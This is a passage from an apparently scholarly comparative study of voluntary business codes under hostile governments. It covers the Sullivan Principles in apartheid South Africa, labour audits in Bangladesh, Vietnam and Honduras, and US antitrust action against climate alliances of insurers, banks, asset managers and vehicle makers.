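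The clearest political demand came in 1984 with a seventh principle, that companies should work to eliminate laws and customs that impeded "social, economic, and political justice". Möckel notes that it was never clear how companies should do this or how anyone would check.

### How the state responded

Neither Seidman nor *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* records a prosecution of any signatory for desegregating its workplace, though neither set out to count prosecutions. A letter that Union Carbide sent Sullivan in April 1977 suggests why there may have been few. Four of its mines and factories had no "whites-only" signs. A fifth had removed them about a year earlier, before the code existed, "without repercussions", and a sixth had removed them the week before the letter. One sign remained on a women's toilet at the Johannesburg head office, where other tenants shared the building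 and some people had resisted its removal. The company thought the best way to keep the signs down was to "be quiet about it".

Pik Botha, the foreign minister, and P. W. Botha, who became prime minister in 1978, both accepted the principles. Wiehahn told Sullivan's representatives that companies should apply the code vigorously even if that meant breaking "petty and outdated apartheid laws". W. J. De Villiers, a mining executive who represented the ruling National Party in talks with Sullivan's representatives, was more cautious. He said he supported the code but defended separate toilets as a matter of culture and warned against foreign interference.

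The authorities treated workers much more harshly than they treated companies. In November 1979 Ford dismissed more than 700 black strikers at its assembly plant in Port Elizabeth. The company later reopened its employment offices to rehire them, but the local head of the security police said his officers were still holding about twenty men for questioning. Fluor, another American company, dismissed some 6,500 African workers who went on strike at a coal-to-oil plant it was building. The strikers were then forced out to the "homelands", the territories assigned to black Africans under apartheid.

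Signatories could desegregate their canteens, but companies could not act freely where state security was involved. They could not choose to stop supplying the army, and in 1983 the government ordered Standard Oil of California to sell to the police and the military.

### The Protection of Businesses Act

The government also passed the *Protection of Businesses Act, 1978 (No. 99 of 1978)*, which was less of a threat to the code than it looked. The Act took effect on 4 August 1978. It barred anyone without permission from the minister of economic affairs from supplying information about a business to comply with an order, direction or letter of request from abroad in a civil case. The penalty was a fine of up to 2,000 rand, two years in prison or both. The Act also stopped South African courts from enforcing many foreign judgments about producing and trading goods.

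This wording does not cover a questionnaire that a company answers as a member of a voluntary code. No court ordered General Motors to report to Arthur D. Little, and the signatories kept reporting after 1978. The Act is closer to China's Order 835, which deals with demands under foreign law, than to Order 834's rules on collecting supply-chain information. The Act replaced a similar ban from 1974, three years before Sullivan published his principles, so the original ban can hardly have been aimed at them.

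The Act could still have mattered if someone had wanted to check the companies' answers in court. If American shareholders had sued a company for misreporting its treatment of black workers, its South African managers would have needed the minister's permission to obey an American court's order for the records. The Act therefore allowed voluntary disclosure but made compulsory disclosure harder, which helped any company whose records were less favorable than its questionnaire answers.

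### What workers gained

The best figures on promotion show modest gains. Seidman reports that black, Coloured and Asian employees (Coloured was the official term for people of mixed descent and some indigenous groups) held 3% of supervisory posts at signatory companies in 1977 and 16% in 1993. Many signatories had left by 1993, so the two figures describe different groups of companies. There is no evidence that signatories narrowed the gap between average black and white wages. The long recession was partly to blame, because companies that were not hiring had few posts to offer.

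*Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa* (Bernasek and Porter, 1997) examined employment growth, wages and promotion at a sample of signatories and judged the code's effect "modest at best". A Los Angeles Times article (1986) was more positive, claiming that many American companies now met higher standards of affirmative action in South Africa than at home, but it warned that society outside the workplace had not changed as quickly.

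Workers disagreed too. Pat Horn, who taught literacy to factory workers, recalled that people at American companies generally did better than those at South African ones. Emma Mashinini, a union leader, saw little difference and called the code "just good cosmetics for the outside world". Another union leader said companies pointed to their integrated canteens as a reason workers did not need a union. Seidman found that "The what?" was the most common answer black union activists gave when asked about the Sullivan Principles in the mid-1980s.

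The Colgate dispute shows how workers could use the code when they knew about it. Chris Bonner, an organiser for the Chemical Workers' Industrial Union, wrote to Sullivan in December 1980 that Colgate was refusing to meet the union despite having signed his code. Inside the plant, a shop steward cited the principles when a foreman ordered a black worker out of the white changing room, but the worker still had to leave. Colgate gave way in August 1981, after a sixteen-month dispute. By then the union had called a national boycott of Colgate soap and toothpaste, and two-thirds of the voters had backed a strike. The code let the union appeal to principles the company had publicly accepted, but the threat to sales and production probably did more to win the agreement.

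### Why Sullivan told companies to leave

In May 1985 Sullivan said he would call on American companies to leave South Africa if the government did not dismantle apartheid within two years. The government refused him a visa during that period. When the deadline passed in 1987, he withdrew his support for the code and asked the companies to leave, arguing that their presence could now only be interpreted as support for the regime. Ten years of integrated canteens had not given black South Africans political rights, and the code had no way to do so, though Sullivan did not conclude that the canteens were worthless.

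The regime continued after Sullivan left. Congress had already written the principles into the Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, overriding President Reagan's veto, and the grading of companies continued until 1994. But the regime became less independent and its funding shrank, and it soon mattered little in the United States or South Africa.

Defenders of the code argue that companies hurt the people it was meant to help when they left. Reid Weedon, who ran the grading at Arthur D. Little, described a manager who had raised his company's grade from the lowest to the highest. The next day the American parent announced that it had sold the business, and the new South African owners told him to stop running it as a charity. Brands leaving Myanmar faced the same problem. An Exxon spokesperson told Multinational Monitor that critics overlooked how much had changed, including the organisation of black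 unions. Colgate's workers might have disputed a company's claim to credit for those unions.

Opponents called the code "corporate camouflage". Signatories paid taxes to the apartheid state, and some supplied it, even if they had desegregated their canteens. By 1985 the non-racial trade unions backed full withdrawal, knowing that some of their members would lose their jobs. Their position deserves particular weight because the code's defenders claimed to speak for these workers.

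Both judgements are largely right, since factory conditions could improve even as apartheid lasted longer. The charge that the code gave companies a reason to stay is also easy to support, because universities that practised selective investment could keep their shares in companies with good grades. It is harder to say how many companies would otherwise have left. In 1971 almost no shareholders wanted General Motors to leave South Africa, so a code would have delayed very little. By the early 1980s campaigners were much stronger, and the grades probably let companies stay somewhat longer.

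### Whether investment explains the tolerance

The government's need for foreign money is a common explanation for its restraint, and the evidence partly supports it. Investors had pulled large sums out after police killed protesters at Sharpeville in 1960, and foreign companies controlled much of the country's manufacturing. In May 1979 the labour minister, Fanie Botha, defended the Wiehahn reforms partly by arguing that banning black unions would bring more pressure from abroad. But he was explaining a change in the law for all employers, and neither history quotes an official saying that the government spared a signatory to keep its investment.

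South African employers had their own reasons to want the same changes. As early as 1971, an industrial council for the metal trades complained that skilled artisans were scarce, and job reservation made the shortage worse by keeping black workers out of skilled posts. In a survey submitted to the Wiehahn Commission in 1977, only 17 of 454 firms were firmly opposed to both black unions and the weaker works committees that employers tended to prefer, while 181 would accept unions. The government changed the law for all companies when it could have exempted only American ones, which suggests that the skills shortage mattered at least as much as American capital.

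Neither explanation is needed for the first two years, when the law still required separate facilities. The government appointed the Wiehahn Commission in July 1977, four months after the code appeared. Few officials would have wanted to prosecute General Motors for not posting segregation signs on its toilets while a commission was considering whether the law should require them.

The code also required the government to give up very little. Many in the National Party already accepted that "petty apartheid", the segregation of places such as toilets and canteens, was finished, and Pik Botha campaigned for parliament in 1979 on a promise to abolish it. The government kept the homelands, however, and continued to move black people there by force. The condition the companies set in 1977 had kept the code from addressing those policies, which probably protected it better than the money did.

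The years after 1983 are a harder test of the investment explanation. If the government had valued American investment above all, it would not have ordered an American oil company to supply its army. It would also have been most accommodating in 1985, when Sullivan threatened to take the investment away, but it declared a state of emergency that summer.

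## Factory audits across countries: how much the host state matters

Bangladesh, Myanmar, China and South Africa differ in so many ways that their histories alone cannot show how much a hostile government matters. But auditing companies check factories against similar codes in dozens of countries, and researchers have used their records to compare factories under different governments. These comparisons have a serious flaw, because the records contain only the breaches that auditors found.

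### Comparing 43 countries

In *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes*, Toffel, Short and Ouellet (2013) used audits that one of the world's largest social auditing firms carried out from 2004 to 2009. After leaving out countries with fewer than 30 audits, they had 31,915 audits of 14,922 suppliers in 43 countries. More than half of the suppliers made clothes. The researchers found an average of seven breaches per audit. The breaches they counted included child labour, underpayment, excessive hours, unsafe machinery and violations of the right to organise.

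They then estimated how this number varied with conditions in the factory's and the buyer's countries, after adjusting for industry, year, national income, quality of government and the hours inspectors spent on site. The table gives the change in breaches per audit when a condition rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies across the sample.

| Condition | Change in breaches per audit |
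|---|---|
| More labour treaties ratified by the factory's country | 0.95 fewer |
| More press freedom in the factory's country | 1.8 fewer |
| More newspaper articles about child labour in the buyer's country | 3.7 fewer |
| Stricter employment law in the factory's country | no clear effect |

Employment law seemed to matter in combination with treaties. Among countries with weaker employment laws, the model's predicted breaches per audit fall from 11.0 for those with the fewest treaties to 6.5 for those with the most. Among countries with stricter laws, they fall from 12.3 to 4.2. Having more international non-governmental organisations was associated with fewer breaches in rich countries but slightly more breaches in developing ones, perhaps because campaigners go where conditions are bad.

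The press freedom result is the most convincing. If auditors see less in repressive countries, they should record fewer breaches there, but they recorded more, so the true gap between countries with free and unfree media may be larger than 1.8. The treaty result is weaker because, without the statistical adjustments, breaches were slightly more common in countries that had ratified more treaties. Both results also depend heavily on China, which accounted for about two-thirds of the audits, has little press freedom and had ratified few labour treaties.

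Toffel and colleagues conclude that it is dangerous to assume private rules can replace a failed state. Yet their largest estimate is for pressure in the buyer's home market, which seems to support Börzel and Risse's argument that outside pressure can partly substitute for the state. But the study measures this pressure crudely, by counting articles that contain the words "child labor". That count would miss German articles about *Kinderarbeit* and possibly British ones that use the spelling "labour". American buyers commissioned more than two-thirds of the audits, and German buyers, the next largest group, about 14%. The estimate of 3.7 may therefore partly reflect other differences between American buyers and the rest.

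Auditors also recorded about 2.5 more breaches when the buyer paid for the audit than when the factory did. This difference is larger than the one associated with press freedom, though buyers may have paid mainly for audits of factories they already suspected.

Some of these patterns could also arise because buyers choose better factories in some countries than in others. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, addressed part of this problem by following suppliers in 66 countries over time. Suppliers were more likely to improve where outside pressure in their own country was stronger, where buyers took a cooperative approach to monitoring and where auditors were highly trained. A buyer can train auditors and cooperate with factories under any government that lets it in, but it cannot supply sources of outside pressure such as a local press.

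The evidence suggests that similar codes work better in some political settings than in others. It doesn't measure what happens when a government turns against a private regime. Treaties and press freedom change slowly, and countries with more of both also differ from others in ways that statistical adjustments can't fully account for.

### Why auditors rarely find attacks on unions

A total of seven breaches per factory doesn't show which rules auditors can check. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (Anner, 2012) examined this by coding 805 audits that the Fair Labor Association (FLA) published between 2002 and 2010. The FLA is an American non-profit whose board represents companies, universities and non-governmental organisations, and companies provide well over half its budget. It hires auditing firms to inspect a random sample of its members' suppliers.

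Anner, a labour scholar, compared these audits with the 19 complaints from outsiders that the FLA investigated in the same period. He also used the FLA's figures for how often it fully or partly fixed a problem between 2007 and 2010.

| Area | Share of breaches in audits | Share of breaches in complaints | Fixed fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | 40% | 13% | 79% |
| Pay, benefits and hours | 31% | not given | 55% to 79%, depending on the issue |
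| Right to organise, bargain and strike | 5% | 32% | 38.5% |

The 5% proves little on its own, because managers have no union to break up in factories where nobody has tried to form one. The complaints are also too few for a reliable comparison, and Anner accepts that workers' representatives probably choose to complain about union rights.

His comparison of the FLA's findings with two expert rankings of countries on labour rights is harder to explain away. The rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with each other (1 would mean perfect agreement), but the FLA's findings on union rights had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.31 with them. Guatemala was among the worst violators in both rankings, yet the FLA's auditors did not record a single breach of the right to organise there in nine years. A sample of factories can differ from the country as a whole, but it would be surprising if every Guatemalan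 factory in the sample respected its workers' right to organise.

Anner's explanation is partly technical. An auditor can check wages against a payroll and measure noise with a meter, but efforts to weaken a union are harder to detect. Managers can promote union leaders, threaten them or dismiss them for some other stated reason, and each act may look innocent on its own. Connecting these acts takes more time and trust from workers than a short audit allows.

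He also argues that companies have little interest in finding these breaches. Child labour in a supplier's factory embarrasses a brand, while a strong union can raise its costs and interrupt its deliveries. Companies that dislike a strict monitor can switch to a more lenient one, so monitors have a reason not to press them. During the talks that led to the FLA, unions proposed warning governments of possible consequences for restricting labour rights. The companies threatened to leave, and the unions eventually walked out.

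The FLA's response to a dispute in Honduras supports this explanation. In 2008 the clothing company Russell Athletic announced that it would close a factory whose union was negotiating with management. The FLA's auditors reported no proof "beyond a shadow of doubt" of hostility to the union. An ILO consultant found that the auditors had given workers' testimony almost no weight and had interviewed workers in groups inside the factory, sometimes with a manager outside the door. He concluded that the union was a significant reason for the closure. The FLA still accepted the company's economic explanation until about 110 universities had ended or not renewed their contracts with Russell. The company then reopened the factory and recognised the union.

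Unions were legal in Honduras, so state repression cannot be the only reason auditors miss attacks on unions. But legal unions could also publicize those attacks abroad, which would have been much more dangerous for workers in China or Vietnam. Those two countries had 55% of the workers at FLA members' suppliers by 2010, up from 47% in 2005.

### When the law forbids what the code requires

Vietnamese law allows only one union federation, which the Communist Party controls. The FLA's code guarantees workers a union of their own choosing, so every Vietnamese factory should have failed that part of the audit. Yet auditors typically found about one breach of union rights per factory, much as they did elsewhere. The two breaches they recorded at one adidas supplier were that someone had removed the suggestion boxes for "maintenance" and that management had not registered the collective agreement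 properly.

Better Work, a joint programme of the ILO and the World Bank, assessed Vietnamese factories against the ILO's standards and found in 2010 that all failed on independent unions. The FLA's early audits had generally referred only to Vietnamese law. Even a thorough inspection could therefore miss the main problem, because the standard itself accommodated Vietnamese law. The Sullivan Principles had avoided some conflicts with apartheid law in a similar way.

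One Fair Labor Association (FLA) audit in 2008 acknowledged that Vietnamese law was incompatible with its code. It recommended that workers be free to join health and safety committees, which are useful but cannot call a strike or negotiate pay. At Foxconn, Apple's supplier in China, the FLA told management to delete a ban on illegal strikes from the employee handbook. Anner points out that this did not give workers a right to strike, because Chinese law still did not grant one.

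The FLA investigated no complaints from Vietnam between 2002 and 2010, even though workers there often went on strike. Anner (2015), in *Labor control regimes and worker resistance in global supply chains*, reports 387 strikes in Vietnam in 2006 and 978 in 2011, most of them without the official unions. Workers hid their leaders for fear of arrest, so managers negotiated with the crowd and judged support for an offer by the applause. Workers won at least one demand in 95% of the 97 strikes Anner studied. The Vietnamese state tolerated short strikes over pay at a single factory, but not coordinated or political ones.

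### State, market and employer control

Vietnam is Anner's example of state control, in which law and police prevent workers from organising independently. In Bangladesh, he argues, the main obstacle was the labour market, because workers who could easily lose their jobs and struggle to find others were afraid to join a union. In Honduras, employers suppressed organising themselves, sometimes with threats of violence. An organiser at the Russell factory found a drawing of a decapitated figure on her sewing machine.

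Anner presents these patterns as dominant but not exclusive. That qualification is necessary because police and courts have been involved in Bangladesh's garment disputes often enough to make "market control" an incomplete description. Distinguishing the patterns still helps predict what private pressure can achieve. A buyer can threaten to stop ordering from an employer who intimidates a union, and it can pay more to a factory that raises wages. But when the state forbids the union, the factory may be unable to obey the buyer without breaking the law.

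Anner (2017), in *Monitoring Workers’ Rights*, argues that voluntary programmes have achieved little for the right to organise in labour-repressive countries, and that most production in industries such as clothing takes place there. The programmes cannot punish violators as a state can, and they lack the leverage of activist campaigns. Anner is also sceptical of committees of workers and managers where the employer or the state controls the unions. Anner (2018) also blames buyers, whose low prices and short deadlines leave committees little room to deal with overtime or anything else that costs money.

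### An experiment with safety committees

Safety committees had a better chance in Bangladesh, where, after Rana Plaza, the law required every factory with at least 50 workers to set one up. Owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining, and the state did little to enforce the law. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* tested whether foreign buyers could enforce it instead.

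Boudreau, an economist, worked with the Alliance, the North American buyers' group, in 2017 and 2018. She randomly assigned 41 factories to the Alliance's committee programme and 43 to wait for it. The 84 factories employed nearly 92,000 workers. At each factory in the first group, four committee members received two days of training, and the committee agreed a plan of action. For six months the Alliance checked the committee's progress through documents, calls and visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked suspension by all 29 buyers.

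Compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations on average, mainly because committees met more often and assessed more risks. An index of safety conditions and awareness improved by 0.16 standard deviations. Both effects are small. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15%. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity. The gains came mostly from well-managed factories, while badly managed ones did not improve and their workers became less satisfied. About ten months after the start, compliance was still higher, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

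The Alliance helped fund the research but had no right to veto its publication. Random assignment also removes a problem in the comparisons between countries, because buyers did not choose which factories would enter the programme first. Managers in both groups may have exaggerated, but Boudreau (2024) notes in the supplement that this biases the result only if the programme itself changed how truthfully people answered.

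The experiment shows that private enforcement can make a modest difference when the state has passed a law and does not enforce it but lets others do so. It does not show that buyers could have created the committees against the government's will. Before a factory could take part, the Alliance had to confirm that its workers had democratically chosen their representatives, and buyers often had to arrange a new election. The programme also relied on the threat of suspension, which the High Court ruled unlawful in 2019, after the Alliance had closed.

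### Reading audits under repression

Clinic visits fell in the experiment, but the factories recorded slightly more injuries in their official registers because they logged more minor ones. Boudreau had anticipated this. Stronger committees can prevent accidents and also encourage workers to report them, so recorded injuries may rise even as a factory becomes safer.

Repression can have the opposite effect. Suppose a factory has ten breaches and inspectors find 80% of them, so they record eight. Then the police start arresting union members, the number of breaches rises to 15, and inspectors find only 40%, so they record six. A buyer comparing the two reports would see 25% fewer breaches, although the actual number had risen by 50%.

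Auditors differ in how much they record even without repression. FLA auditors recorded an average of about 18 breaches per factory, compared with seven in Toffel and colleagues' data. The two groups used different checklists, so the FLA's factories were not necessarily worse. A fall in recorded breaches after a crackdown is therefore evidence of better conditions only if the same checks continued, with auditors of similar skill and workers as willing to talk as before. Separate figures for each type of breach would help. If union-related complaints fell but reports of blocked exits did not, that would suggest workers had become afraid to talk.

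The right to organise is the part of a private regime most vulnerable to a hostile state. A government can abolish this right without closing a factory or turning away an inspector, and a manager who follows the buyer's code may then risk prosecution. Auditors were poor at detecting violations of the right even where unions were legal, so their reports may barely change when the state bans unions.

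Audits of pay depend less on the host state, because auditors can compare wages with the legal minimum and most governments do not object to that. But employers can falsify payrolls, and auditors usually need someone on the production line to tell them about unrecorded overtime.

Building safety depends least on workers' willingness to speak up, and a repaired column stays repaired after the engineer leaves. Building safety is therefore fairly resistant to intimidation, but not to a ban on the engineers, which the Accord narrowly avoided in 2018. Fire safety also depends on workers speaking up, because a manager can unlock an exit for the inspection and lock it again the next morning.

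## United States: climate agreements between companies and antitrust law

Banks in a climate alliance promise to cut the emissions they finance, and they mainly need the state to treat their cooperation as legal. Since 2023, American officials have used antitrust law against alliances of insurers, banks and asset managers, and against an agreement between truck makers and California. By early December 2026, two of the alliances had closed and a third had dropped its central commitment, though no court had found that any of them had broken antitrust law.

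### Why an agreement to restrict output is suspect

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A hypothetical example shows why limits on output get so much attention. Four producers each sell 25 tonnes at $100 a tonne. Each tonne costs $60 to make, and every tonne they withhold raises the price by $1.

| Situation | Output of each firm that cuts | Price per tonne | Its profit |
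|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts | 25 tonnes | $100 | $1,000 |
| One firm cuts by 10% | 22.5 tonnes | $102.50 | $956 |
| All four cut by 10% | 22.5 tonnes | $110 | $1,125 |

A firm that cuts output alone loses money, which is why a well-meaning firm wants an agreement with its competitors. But when firms cut output together, they all earn more at their customers' expense, whether they want higher profits or cleaner air.

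Courts judge agreements by one of two standards. They condemn some outright, or "per se", which means that a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed. Price-fixing between competitors is the usual example. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal antitrust agencies, puts output limits in this category too. Its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) quotes a Supreme Court opinion that a manufacturers' cartel which cuts output to raise prices "ought to be, per se unlawful".

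Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show harm to competition in a particular market. The companies can then point to benefits, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved them. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs usually lose. A shared method of measuring emissions would probably get this treatment, a joint cap on production might not, and many climate commitments fall between the two.

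Good intentions are of limited help under either standard. In 1978 a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence. The precedent matters to any safety pact between competitors, including the alleged coordination to slow AI development that a lawsuit challenged in 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

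Competitors have more protection from antitrust law when a government is involved. They may jointly ask the government for a rule, and a state may restrict competition by law. Private companies share the state's immunity only if the restriction follows a clearly stated state policy and state officials actively supervise it. Companies can therefore lobby together for an emissions limit and obey it once it is law, but they take a legal risk if they agree among themselves to adopt the same limit.

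### The cost of staying in

A company can have good reason to leave an alliance long before a judge rules on it. Plaintiffs who win a federal antitrust damages case generally receive three times their losses, and can collect the whole sum from any one member of the agreement. In a hypothetical case, customers blame an alliance of insurers for $400m in extra costs. If they won, the award would be $1.2bn, so a member that puts the chance of losing at 2% faces an expected cost of up to $24m. The member also has to pay lawyers to search its emails and defend it, and seldom recovers that money even if it wins.

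In the compliance condition used earlier, these costs belong in S, the penalty the firm can expect from the state for cooperating. L, the firm's loss if its partners punish it, was tiny. A garment factory that defied the Accord could lose all its large customers, whereas an insurer that resigned from a climate alliance lost access to some meetings, the use of a logo and perhaps some goodwill. Officials therefore needed only a case that a company's lawyers could not dismiss, even if it might fail in court. Such a case was easier to make because the courts had so little experience with climate alliances.

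### The insurers leave

The United Nations convened the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021. Its members pledged to bring the greenhouse gas emissions linked to their insurance business to net zero by 2050 and to work with high-emitting clients towards that goal.

Twenty-three Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance on 15 May 2023. The alliance had 30 members at the time, according to Debevoise's *Net Zero Insurance Alliance* (2023). State attorneys general are their states' chief legal officers and can bring antitrust cases themselves. In the letter, they raised legal concerns and asked for documents (Utah Attorney General, 2023). They also blamed the pressure to cut emissions for higher insurance costs and high petrol prices, according to Wells's *Republican AGs pen critical letter to NZIA members conveying “legal concerns”* (2023).

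More than a dozen insurers left within three weeks, according to S&P Global, so at most 17 of the 30 remained unless others joined. Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, left on 25 May. McGuireWoods' *State Attorneys General Activity on the Rise* reports that at least seven members had left by that date, including five of the eight founders. The United Nations' environment programme closed the alliance in 2024 and replaced it with a discussion forum.

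Given the timing, the letter is the most likely cause of most of the departures. No new president had taken office, and the Biden administration's antitrust agencies had not said whether they saw a problem. But two founders had evidently seen the risk and left before the letter. Munich Re left at the end of March, saying that insurers could do little together without serious antitrust risk, and Zurich left in April.

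Other alliances received similar warnings. In September 2023, Tennessee's attorney general wrote on behalf of several states to members of an alliance of financial service providers. He warned that their commitments might break antitrust and consumer protection laws, and noted that many of the signatories were direct competitors (Tennessee Attorney General, 2023).

### The banks leave later

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance also started in 2021, and its members pledged to align their lending and investments with net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). On 3 October 2025 it announced that the remaining members had voted to close it immediately.

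Legal pressure is harder to separate from politics in the banks' case. Nineteen state attorneys general demanded documents about the Net-Zero Banking Alliance from six large American banks in October 2022, and all six stayed in the alliance for another two years. They left between December 2024 and January 2025, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election on a promise of more oil and gas drilling. If the legal demands alone had been enough to make the banks leave, they would probably have left much sooner. Insurers may have been more worried about state action because the states regulate insurance, while the federal government has more power over the biggest banks.

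Antitrust was still part of the banks' decision. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* attributes the first departures to fear of lawsuits and says the exodus accelerated once Trump took office. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) mentions allegations by American lawmakers that membership breached antitrust rules. An election can make a remote legal threat likely, so the legal and political explanations overlap. Banks may also have wanted to finance more oil and gas or to avoid a quarrel with the new government, and legal risk would have been a more respectable reason to give for leaving.

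The departures spread to Canada and beyond (ESG Dive, 2025). A bank in Toronto or London may leave to protect its American business, but also because the alliance is less useful without the big American banks. Once the largest competitors are free to take on clients that members turn down, the remaining members stand to lose more business.

The alliance loosened its requirements in 2025 to try to survive, and in August its steering group went further and proposed replacing membership with a "framework initiative" that would offer guidance. Its published guidance is still available but is not binding.

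The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative also lost members and loosened its terms, but it survived in name. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, resigned. That October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, citing "jurisdictional realities", according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

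Companies that left did not necessarily abandon their own targets. Singapore's three big banks said they would continue with their plans after the banking alliance closed. But a bank that sets its own target can relax it without having to explain the change to other banks.

### Texas against three asset managers

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, investment managers that own shares in most large American companies, including competing coal producers. The states claimed that the three firms had together used their shareholdings to make the producers mine less coal, which raised its price. The suit relied on the Sherman Act and on the Clayton Act, which restricts share purchases that may substantially reduce competition.

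The defendants' trade associations replied that this is ordinary shareholding. SIFMA's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association* (2025) argued that the Clayton Act lets shareholders who don't control a company vote their shares and talk to the company. The FTC and the Justice Department supported the states in a joint statement in May 2025. According to MLex's *US DOJ, FTC file statement of interest over antitrust safe harbors* (2025), the agencies accepted that the law protects most index-fund investing and much advocacy on how companies are run, but said it doesn't protect the use of commonly managed shares to harm competition.

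On 1 August 2025 the judge let most of the case, by then brought by 13 states, proceed. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, he found enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement in how the three had joined climate initiatives in the same period, and in their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". He also relied on their votes against coal company directors over the disclosure of climate risk. Most of the separate claims that BlackRock had misled customers about funds it did not market as green went ahead too.

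A judge at this stage must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the judge did not find that anyone had conspired. A shared belief is also weak evidence of a secret agreement, because investors can worry about the climate without consulting one another. The ruling was still alarming for members of climate alliances. They had signed public pledges to show that they were serious, and the states could now use those pledges as evidence against them.

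The states would still have to prove that the investors caused the higher prices. They point to lower output and higher prices in certain coal markets between 2019 and 2022, but the pandemic and the recovery from it disrupted all energy markets in those years. The investors also may not have gained from higher coal prices, because their funds own shares in power companies that buy coal as well as in the companies that sell it.

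Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5m, a small sum for a company of its size, but its promises about future conduct matter more. For five years, Vanguard will not urge any company held by its American funds to take particular steps to cut emissions. It must leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network, and stay out of organisations that require climate commitments from their members. It also may not sell shares, or threaten to sell them, to make a company act in a certain way. *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this last promise the most notable, and it removes Vanguard's leverage on every subject.

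BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the case, arguing in March that claims on behalf of electricity buyers were too far removed from coal (Law360, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*). The argument could matter a great deal because federal law generally allows only direct buyers to claim damages for an overcharge, and few households buy coal. *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that on 2 November the judge narrowed the case but kept claims that Iowa and Nebraska had brought for their electricity consumers.

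The next day's elections may matter more than the ruling. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas and Iowa, among other states, and *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that observers think this could doom the suit. Nathan Johnson, who takes over in Texas in January 2027, intends to review all the lawsuits of his predecessor, Ken Paxton, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026). Johnson has criticised the office's politicisation, but in KETR's *Texas Republicans built the attorney general’s office into a conservative machine* (2026) he names antitrust enforcement as one of the non-partisan functions he wants to focus on, so he might continue the suit. Even if he drops it, Vanguard has already paid and made its promises.

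### California's agreements with car and truck makers

The federal Clean Air Act lets California ask for a waiver to set stricter vehicle standards than the rest of the country. California twice made a deal with manufacturers while the federal government was contesting those standards or was likely to.

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars nationwide by about 3.7% a year through model year 2026. The first Trump administration was preparing weaker federal standards. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry within weeks and closed it in February 2020 without taking action. In August 2020, the four companies and Volvo Cars signed binding contracts with the state.

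The second deal was the Clean Truck Partnership of July 2023. Truck makers agreed to follow California's rules on selling zero-emission trucks and limiting pollution from diesel engines, and the state relaxed some of the requirements in return. The truck makers promised to comply whatever the courts decided about the state's authority. FTC staff called this promise the "Dead Hand Provision" because it could outlive the rules.

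In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that cancelled the waivers behind California's truck rules. On 12 August the FTC announced that it was closing an antitrust investigation because truck manufacturers had given it written promises about their agreement with California. The manufacturers stated that the agreement was unenforceable, that none of them had ever tried to enforce it and that each would decide independently what to sell. Daimler Truck North America (2025) set out its promises in a letter to the FTC's chairman dated 10 August. The manufacturers had also just sued California to escape the agreement.

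| | Carmakers' agreement, 2019 | Clean Truck Partnership, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories' share of the US market | About 30% of cars | About 99% of heavy trucks |
| Form | Separate contracts with California | One document signed by competitors |
| Main restriction | Average emissions of new cars | Sales of zero-emission trucks and diesel emissions |
| Companies' attitude under investigation | Stayed in | Disowned it |
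| Result | Justice Department closed its inquiry | FTC closed its inquiry after obtaining promises |

The legal differences favoured the carmakers. A customer who disliked a Ford could buy from General Motors or Toyota, which had not signed, while a haulage company had almost no other manufacturer to buy from. The truck makers had also signed a single document, so one might have been able to sue another for selling too many diesel trucks. Nobody had tried this, but the FTC treated it as a serious problem because the risk of a lawsuit alone could make a company compete less hard.

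But these differences may not have decided the outcome. California's authority was in doubt in both cases, because the first Trump administration had withdrawn the state's waiver for cars in September 2019, before the carmakers signed their contracts. Neither agency took its case to court, so neither deal was legally tested. The FTC said that closing its investigation did not mean there had been no violation.

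The companies' own interests probably mattered most. In 2019 the carmakers preferred a compromise with California to years of uncertainty, and they kept to it while the Justice Department investigated them. By 2025 the truck makers already wanted to leave their agreement, and the FTC's inquiry gave them a good reason to do so as well as putting pressure on them. Political timing also helped the carmakers. A friendlier administration took office less than a year after the Justice Department dropped its inquiry, whereas the truck makers faced more than three years of a hostile one.

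### Prices and elected government

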